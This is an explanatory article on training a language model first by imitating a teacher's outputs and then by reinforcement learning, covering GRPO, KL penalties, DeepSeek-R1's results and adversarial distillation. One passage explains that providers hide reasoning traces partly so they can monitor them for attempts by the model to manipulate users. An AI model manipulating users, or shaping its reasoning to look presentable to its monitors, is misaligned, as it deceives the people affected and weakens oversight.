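# Reinforcement learning after imitation: how a model trained on another model's outputs can improve beyond them

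## The two stages of training and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning after imitation is a way of training a language model in two stages. In the imitation stage, a developer trains a new model, the *student*, to reproduce text written by a stronger model, the *teacher*. Researchers also call this stage distillation, or supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the student attempts tasks by itself, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

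After the student learns to imitate its teacher, RL makes it succeed more often, and it can succeed at tasks where the teacher failed. The RL stage can also run without the teacher, which makes it hard to say how much of the finished student's ability came from the teacher.

### How a model writes, and why companies hide some of it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. After "the square root of nine is", the token "three" might get a probability of 0.9, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

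$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which developers adjust θ until the model predicts the next token well across much of the public internet. Imitation and RL come afterwards and also change only θ.

Software draws the tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Each token also becomes input for the next, so a model can write out the steps of a calculation that it could not do in a single step. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes on its way to an answer, including equations, false starts and checks. OpenAI used RL to train its o1 model to make better use of such traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American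 school mathematics contest, with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI decided to show o1's users only a model-written summary of each trace. A trace that the provider withholds is called *hidden reasoning*. OpenAI's reasons were user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring traces for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. Monitoring is a reason to withhold traces because a trace is decent evidence of what a model is doing only if nobody has trained the model to make it presentable, and an unpolished trace may contain things a company would rather not publish. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other models from being trained on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*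 later came close to agreeing with him, explaining that traces are especially valuable as training data because they can hold information that the final answer leaves out. Other providers of reasoning models typically obscure the full trace too, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### One problem, both stages

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, print an algebra problem that one of their models worked on in training. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for any a greater than 1. Setting a = 3 makes it concrete:

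$$\sqrt{3-\sqrt{3+x}}=x$$

Squaring both sides, rearranging and squaring again gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four solutions: 1, −2, roughly 2.3 and roughly −1.3. Squaring can introduce solutions that the original equation lacks, so each one has to be checked. Only x = 1 satisfies the original equation (√(3 + 1) is 2, and √(3 − 2) is 1), so the answer is 1.

Suppose a teacher has written all this out, including the test of each candidate. In the imitation stage, the developer feeds the student the problem followed by the teacher's text. At every position, training adjusts θ slightly to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote. One solution changes θ very little, but after thousands of them the student squares, factors and tests candidates much as the teacher does, including on equations outside its training data. Nothing in the procedure checks the mathematics, so if the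 teacher had written 0 at the end, training would have pushed the student towards 0 just as strongly.

If the trace in this example were hidden, a developer could collect only the last line, "the sum is 1", and would have no demonstration of testing the candidates, the step where most of the difficulty lies.

In the RL stage, the student gets the problem without a solution and writes several complete attempts, called *rollouts*. Guo and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per question. In an invented example, five of the sixteen end in the correct answer, 1, six end in 0 because they added up all four candidates, and five end in about 3.3 because they discarded the negative candidates and kept 2.3. A short program compares each final answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a *verifiable reward*, meaning a reward that a mechanical check can compute.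 For code, the check can be unit tests, and for a formal proof, it can be a proof checker. The training algorithm then makes the five successful rollouts more likely and the other eleven less likely. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares rollouts on the same question with one another.

The teacher plays no part in this, since the answer key came with the problem. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a rollout can earn it with a method the teacher never used. For example, a rollout could set y = √(3 + x). Then x² = 3 − y and y² = 3 + x, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives y² − x² = x + y. Since x + y is positive, dividing by it gives y = x + 1. This reduces the fourth-degree equation to x² + x − 2 = 0, which has only two candidates to test and so leaves fewer chances for error. If some rollouts happen on this method and succeed more often than the rest, training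 shifts the student towards it, regardless of which method the teacher used.

When all sixteen rollouts end in a wrong answer, they all score 0, so none ranks above the others and the question contributes nothing to training. A student therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before RL can train it to solve the problem regularly. Much of the debate over teachers depends on this limitation.

### From Go to reasoning models

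Training by imitation and then by reinforcement learning predates today's language models. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind first beat a human professional at full-sized Go. The team first trained a neural network to predict human players' next moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time on positions outside the training set. The team then copied the network's parameters into a new network, which played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

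The update rules for the two stages are nearly the same. With *s* for the board position, *a* for the move and *z* for the result of the game, they are

$$\text{imitation: }\ \Delta\theta\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\qquad\qquad \text{self-play: }\ \Delta\theta\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,z$$

Imitation training always makes the human's move *a* more likely. In self-play, *a* is the network's own move, and training makes it more likely if the network wins the game and less likely if it loses. Training methods for language models have since become more complicated, but the change from copying to RL is still mostly that the student generates the outputs it trains on and a score multiplies each update.

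The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it had started from. Without searching ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11%. But when Silver and colleagues put the networks inside the full program, which does search ahead, the imitation network was better at proposing moves, even though it was the weaker player. They guessed that this was because humans pick from a diverse set of promising moves while RL concentrates on the single best one. DeepMind later trained a successor from the rules and self-play alone, which suggests that the imitation stage wasn't necessary in Go.

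Language models took up the same order of training. Guo and colleagues note that imitation followed by RL was already widely used by the time of R1, and give OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as an example. InstructGPT was trained mainly to give helpful, well-behaved answers, with rewards from a model of human preferences. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 applied the same two stages to reasoning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek published the method and released the model, which did a lot to make the approach common. R1's pipeline starts with imitation of a few thousand worked examples, followed by RL. It then repeats both stages, with the second round of imitation partly on selected outputs from the model itself.

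DeepSeek also tried imitation without RL, fine-tuning six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on around 800,000 solutions from R1 (TheSequence, 2026, *The Trace Is the Teacher*). R1 had itself been trained with RL, so even a model that only imitates can benefit a lot from its teacher's RL training.

### How much came from the teacher?

If the RL stage needs no teacher, how much of the final ability did the teacher supply? The answer is not obvious from DeepSeek's results. The company trained both R1-Zero and R1 from the same pre-trained base model. R1-Zero skipped imitation and went straight to RL, and its score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 scored 59.0% after its first round of imitation, 74.0% after its first round of RL, and 79.8% after a second round of each.

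Going by those numbers, a few thousand examples seem to have produced a very large improvement, yet R1-Zero, which was trained without them, scored higher than R1 did after its first round of RL and only about two points below the finished R1. The comparison is imperfect because R1's RL stage included an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance in Guo and colleagues' tests. R1-Zero's training also included some output from other models. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model on ordinary web pages and books, and it acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include these on purpose.

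Guo and colleagues credit RL. They think a pre-trained model already has great potential for reasoning, and that releasing it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They also suspect that imitating human solutions hinders this, because people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, emphasizes the teacher's contribution. It argues that a model that has imitated good solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in RL, so it learns from more advanced examples, and each cycle builds on the last.

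These positions conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek's evidence comes from a base model with 671 billion parameters that could already solve about one AIME problem in six. A weaker student might fail all sixteen rollouts on most of those problems, and RL might not get started without a teacher's worked solutions. That would fit the CNAS account, though CNAS only describes the mechanism and concedes that outside analysts lack the models and data to measure its effect in the Chinese systems it is worried about.

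### Authorized and adversarial distillation

Developers routinely use distillation, usually to make a smaller model that runs faster, costs less or fits on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as authorized when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. According to CNAS, Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI has offered business customers tools for doing it. Outsiders usually have only the teacher's text, but an authorized developer may also have access to its internal probabilities, which carry more information.

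*Adversarial distillation* is the unauthorized use of one model's outputs to train another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it in similar words but adds that the use is systematic. CNAS defines it more narrowly, as large-scale extraction from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, which would exclude an American start-up that broke the same terms of service. The broader definition is more useful for the science of training, but even under it, adversarial distillation differs from other distillation only in lacking permission. The same text produces the same update to θ whether or not the developer had a right to use it.

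The matter reached policymakers in 2026, after Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI later claimed, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), that such copying is the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Cutting those companies off from the models they copy would set them back badly if the agencies are right, but much less if RL supplies most of the ability.

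## What the student learns from the teacher's outputs, and where imitation stops

Imitation makes the teacher's tokens more likely by lowering a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*. With p_T for the teacher's distribution over responses and p_θ for the student's, the loss on a prompt *x* is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

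The 𝔼 stands for an average over the responses the teacher might write, which developers estimate from the responses they have. A teacher token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student assigned it a probability of 0.9, but about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, so training acts mostly on tokens to which the student assigned a low probability.

### What the loss makes the student copy

The loss is closely related to the *forward KL divergence* (KL for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how poorly the student's probabilities fit text that the teacher writes:

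$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathcal L(\theta)-H(p_T)$$

H(p_T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how much its responses vary. Training the student doesn't change it, so any drop in the loss is an equal drop in the divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The student would then give every response, right or wrong, exactly as often as the teacher does.

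Short of that point, forward KL tends to make the student spread its probability over everything the teacher does. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, call this behaviour mode-covering, where a mode is a cluster of similar responses, such as those that solve a problem by the same method. It happens because the fraction inside the logarithm becomes enormous when the student gives almost no probability to a method the teacher sometimes uses. The student gets no matching penalty for writing things the teacher never would, because the average runs only over the teacher's responses.

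Take the equation √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x again, which a solver can attack by squaring twice or by substituting y = √(3 + x). Suppose the teacher squares in 70% of its responses and substitutes in 30%, while the student gets squaring right 80% of the time and substitution only 10% of the time. The loss at the token where the two methods part depends only on how often the student takes each branch, whatever happens afterwards, and it is lowest when the student also splits 70 to 30. The student then solves the equation with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Squaring every time would give 0.80, but the loss would be infinite, because the student would be giving zero probability to something the teacher does. (Reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, tends to concentrate the student on a few of the teacher's solutions instead.)

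A large enough student might learn to substitute properly, but a small one might not. Kim and Baek compare the gap in skill to the one between a college senior and a middle schooler.

### How early errors compound

During imitation training, the student always predicts the next token of a text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake at token 200, it then has to continue a text that the teacher probably would not have written, and the training data may contain nothing similar.

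Ross and Bagnell's bound, a standard result in the theory of imitation learning, describes how bad this can get. Suppose that a response has *T* steps, that the student departs from the teacher with probability at most ε at each step while it is still on the teacher's path, and that it gets every step wrong from its first departure onwards. A departure at step *t* then spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

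$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2$$

A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would make only about εT errors. Doubling the response length would double that number, but for a student that doesn't recover, it would roughly quadruple the bound on errors.

A student can depart from its teacher's outputs without failing, and many departures are harmless changes of wording. If every departure were fatal, students would often fail on long reasoning traces. The mathematics examples on which DeepSeek trained its students averaged 6,094 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A student that made one fatal slip per 10,000 tokens would get through a trace of that length cleanly about 54% of the time, and one that made a fatal slip per 1,000 tokens would do so about 0.2% of the time. Reasoning traces also contain doubts, checks and abandoned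 attempts, so a student that imitates them has seen many examples of what to do after a mistake. Polished solutions leave these out, which is one reason to expect traces and answers to teach different things.

### Answers, explanations and traces

Before companies released reasoning models, developers mostly had ordinary chatbot answers to copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models that imitated ChatGPT and found that they picked up its style, persona and readiness to follow instructions. They were much worse than ChatGPT at factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, but crowd workers still had trouble telling them apart from it. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model, since imitation would not let competitors catch up.

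DeepSeek's six distilled models of January 2025 suggested that conclusion was too general. DeepSeek trained them on 804,745 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only those that were correct and readable. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt on school competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

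| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, imitation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, imitation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, imitation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, imitation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, imitation | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
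| R1 after its first round of RL | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%. These were surprisingly strong results for models trained by imitation, although others of the same size have since done better. The Qwen 32B student also scored far above a 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no teacher. That comparison leaves out the RL used to train the teacher, R1.

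The reasoning examples came from the version saved after R1's first round of RL, although DeepSeek describes the data as R1's output. The 32B student scored only 1.4 points below that version on AIME, but 8.6 points below it on GPQA Diamond, where answers depend more on knowing science. The 70B Llama student did better than the 32B student on GPQA Diamond despite a lower AIME score. This pattern suggests that methods of working pass from teacher to student more easily than knowledge does, though this table alone would not be enough to support that reading.

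We can't tell from the table how much the traces contributed, because base models had also improved since 2023. Measuring that requires holding the student fixed and changing only the text it imitates. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) did this in *Compress-Distill*, with about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. Other models rewrote the traces as short versions that kept the essential steps and averaged between 8.6% and 21% of the original length. A third kind of training target had only the final answer. One student, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 86.2% overall accuracy with the full traces of one teacher, 83.0% or 81.5% with short versions, depending on which model rewrote them, and 78.1% with answers alone.

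Those figures come from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. When Griot and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the same student dropped to 55.0% with answer-only training and almost always wrote until it hit the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped to 18.1%. Training on full traces gave better results in every setup they tested. The final training loss did not predict the answer-only failures, since it was sometimes lower than with full traces. A low loss means only that the student predicts its training text well, even if that text is of little use for training.

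In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that training a student on solutions and explanations without the reasoning traces made it worse at mathematics. Their data was 4,618 correct responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, each with a long trace followed by a solution and a step-by-step explanation. Training on the complete responses raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on the same responses with the traces deleted lowered it from 56.7% to 49.5%.

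Griot and colleagues' short traces kept most of the benefit, whereas these explanations did harm. One possible reason is that the tests differed. Griot and colleagues used many multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic problems that a good student can answer without long exploration, while Li and colleagues' benchmarks included competition problems. Li and colleagues' student had also already gone through instruction training, and a few thousand examples with empty traces may have disrupted useful behavior it had learned. Neither experiment used the summaries that commercial providers show to users, but in both, a student trained on the whole trace learned more than one trained on an account of it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the reasoning would be very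 hard to train on. A developer who reconstructs the missing steps with another model is again training on traces, but they come from that model instead of the teacher.

### Form and correctness

Li and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the student on traces damaged in different ways. Some of the damage made little difference. The student trained on responses that all ended in a wrong answer averaged 63.1%, against 66.3% for the one trained on correct responses. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones still gave 62.0%, even though the traces must have been full of false arithmetic. The score collapsed, to 2.7%, only when every digit was random.

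Disrupting the sequence of reasoning steps did more harm. When Li and colleagues shuffled the steps without changing their content, the student's average score was 56.1%, about where it had started. Inserting steps that didn't belong lowered the average to 44.5%. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%. It had copied the style of a reasoning model without the ability, much like the imitation models of 2023.

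The small differences in these results deserve little weight. Removing half of the sentences with reasoning keywords gave a higher score (65.9%) than removing a fifth of them (62.3%), which makes sense only if scores vary by three or four points by chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 3.2-point drop from wrong answers could therefore be noise, but the 10-point drop from shuffling probably isn't.

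In a larger set of experiments, reported in *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering for correctness did not help. They generated 63,200 responses to mathematics questions and compared several ways of selecting half of them. Their student averaged 40.0 across eight benchmarks when trained on responses that a GPT model had verified, and 41.6 when trained on a random half. No filter did significantly better than keeping every response.

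A long trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be useful to imitate. The imitation loss pushes the student towards whatever the teacher wrote, right or wrong, but the trace may contain one mistake and dozens of sound steps, and it still shows how to break up a problem, test a result and go back. The student doesn't need to learn arithmetic from the trace, because it already did so in pre-training. Li and colleagues found that LoRA worked about as well as updating the whole model, and they too suspect that the student is picking up a pattern of reasoning more than new knowledge. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped traces as moves through a tree of partial solutions, labelled each move as calculation, verification or backtracking, and similarly reported that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviours.

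All of this concerns students that were already competent. Training on random digits would presumably hurt a student that couldn't add, and a student that knew no chemistry would learn little of it from well-organized text with nonsensical content.

### Why a weaker teacher can be the better one

If the student is mainly learning a way of working, the best teacher need not be the best solver. Guha and colleagues had three models answer the same kinds of questions, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen student separately on 31,600 examples from each. Trained on mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2 with QwQ-32B as its teacher, 41.6 with R1 and 30.6 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With code questions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0. Yet R1 is a stronger solver than QwQ-32B, beating it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on the programming benchmark CodeElo and 23 on JEEBench,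 a science and mathematics benchmark.

Griot and colleagues' results tend to support the same conclusion. Their teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and the much smaller gpt-oss-120B, were about equally accurate on the training questions, but gpt-oss-120B wrote traces roughly half as long. With full traces, gpt-oss-120B's students did at least as well as Qwen's in all seven combinations of student and training method. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, a limit that Qwen's small students hit most often.

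The rankings alone don't show why some teachers work better, but forward KL suggests a plausible reason: a student gains most from text close to what it can already produce. QwQ-32B belongs to the same Qwen family as Guha and colleagues' student, so it may write in a way that the student can more easily continue. R1 is nearly a hundred times larger than the student and may take steps that the student can copy but not carry out. Phi-4's poor result looks more like a formatting failure than the effect of a bad teacher, since the student trained on its code examples scored only 0.5 on code.

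Guha and colleagues then built a set of 1.2 million examples, using QwQ-32B as the teacher and sampling 16 responses per question. Their 7B student averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks, while DeepSeek's 7B student of R1 averaged 42.9. The two students started from different Qwen models and trained on different questions, so the teacher explains only part of the gap. Lambert says that open projects have struggled to benefit from switching to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He infers that the leading proprietary models may not be what makes distillation work. The published comparisons are too small to establish that for the large students that matter commercially, but they do show that a stronger teacher does not automatically produce a better student.

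### In what sense the teacher is a ceiling

If imitation worked perfectly and forward KL fell to zero, the student would match the teacher on every problem, both in pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, and in pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Further imitation of the same outputs would not push the student past the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two match. A student that matches its teacher imperfectly could still score higher than the teacher.

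Developers can raise the ceiling somewhat by choosing which outputs to keep. A student that trains only on correct responses, as DeepSeek's did for reasoning problems, is imitating a filtered version of the teacher:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_T(y\mid x)\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ is correct}]}{P_T(\text{correct}\mid x)}$$

If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, a perfect copy of *q* solves it every time, but if the teacher never solves it, filtering leaves no solution to copy. Filtering can therefore raise the limit on the student's accuracy from the teacher's pass@1 towards the teacher's pass@k for large *k*. R1, for example, scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 90.0% with 64. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering, which suggests that little of this improvement carries over to problems outside the training set.

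Students occasionally outscore their teachers. Li and colleagues' student averaged 66.3% on the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, but almost all of the difference comes from two AIME problems and one problem from another contest. Kim and Baek report four cases in which a student beat its teacher, by up to 20.3%. Their training went beyond copying the teacher's text. The students wrote the text themselves while the teacher ranked or scored the tokens, and an added term in the loss strengthened the students' confidence in their own choices.

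In plain imitation, a student may still find a better method than any its teacher uses, perhaps because its pre-training was different. Finding it doesn't lower the loss. Further training raises the probability of the teacher's methods, and since the probabilities have to sum to one, the better method tends to become rarer.

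## How reinforcement learning changes the student, step by step

Under RL, a method better than the teacher's tends to become more common, because the reward doesn't depend on how often the teacher uses it.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train R1, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward, so that training can adjust for whether an attempt did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network. Instead, it has the student attempt the same question several times and uses the average score as the expected reward.

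### One GRPO update

An update starts with a frozen copy of the current student, p_old, which writes a group of *G* rollouts for a question *x*. A checker gives rollout *i* a reward r_i, and the algorithm turns the rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},\qquad m=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-m)^2}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward, *m*, makes the advantage positive for rollouts that score above the mean and negative for those below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, *s*, puts advantages from different questions on a common scale.

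Suppose the student makes eight attempts at √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x and two of them end in the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

For a success rate *p*, the two advantages are √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)), as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out. Whichever outcome is rarer gets the larger weight:

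| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Nearly all the rollouts for such a question get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small.

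Next, the algorithm changes the token probabilities. While the student is still identical to p_old, and leaving aside a penalty described below, the update is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\partial\theta}$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in rollout *i*. This resembles AlphaGo's self-play update, with the advantage in place of the game's result. Training raises the probability of every token in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures.

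All tokens in a rollout share one advantage. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key limitation of GRPO. If a successful rollout includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. If a failed rollout squares both sides correctly but never tests the candidates, training discourages the squaring as well. Training still works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. When a step appears equally often in successes and failures, training raises and lowers its probability by similar amounts. Testing the candidates appears mostly in successes, so it becomes more probable over many groups.

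Rollouts are expensive, so a developer may use one batch for several updates. After the first update, though, the student no longer matches the model that wrote the rollouts, and repeated updates could change it far more than the evidence justifies. GRPO therefore tracks how much each token's probability has changed,

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

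and stops rewarding change beyond a chosen width *c*. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose c = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the student wrote it. Raising that probability above 0.36 in a successful rollout, or lowering it below 0.24 in a failed one, doesn't improve the objective any further. If the developer makes only one update per batch, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

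The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, p_ref, which is usually the student as it stood at the end of imitation (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on worked mathematics solutions. The training used about 144,000 questions, 64 rollouts per question, a β of 0.04, and a learned reward model instead of a mechanical check. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Its score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the training questions related only to the two English benchmarks. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so training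 on some questions can improve its performance on others.

### Why the student has to succeed sometimes

When every rollout fails on a question, each reward equals the mean, so the formula gives every advantage as zero and the reward provides no training signal. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.) *RePO* (2025) notes that the training signal therefore weakens on questions that are much too hard or much too easy. Without a signal from the reward, only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the student back towards where it started.

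If the student solves a question with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *G* rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

If the student succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success only about 1.6% of the time. That chance rises to 14.9% at a success rate of 1% and to 81.5% at 10%. At 0.1%, the developer would need about 1,000 rollouts, on average, for each group that contains a success. Increasing the group size to 64 would raise the chance of a success to only 6.2%.

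A student that goes from 0.1% to 10% accuracy by copying its teacher still usually fails, but about 50 times as many of its groups now contain something to learn from. For this purpose, imitation only has to make success occasional rather than very rare, even if the student's accuracy stays well below the teacher's.

Learning depends on the student's success rate on each question, which a benchmark average can hide. A student that always solves one tenth of the questions and never solves the others averages 10%, yet it would learn nothing from any of them. A question the student never solves may become useful later, if training on easier questions raises the success rate on it above zero.

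### The distribution that training aims for

The KL penalty makes it possible to say exactly where RL would take the student if training worked perfectly. To keep the algebra simple, use the plain reward *r* instead of GRPO's advantages, and let *p* be any distribution over responses to a single question. The objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

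Taking β outside and moving the reward into the logarithm gives

$$J(p)=\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p(y)}$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*, makes it one:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves

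$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible student is p*, the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this reweighting as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

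Suppose the reference model solves a question 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.5. Each correct response gets multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, and each wrong one by 1. The new success rate is

$$\frac{0.1\times7.39}{0.1\times7.39+0.9}\approx0.45$$

A smaller β allows a bigger change. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a β of about 0.23 would raise the same model's success rate to 90%. As β approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%, and p* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. A developer can apply the same filter to a teacher's outputs before imitation, but here it applies to the student's own outputs.

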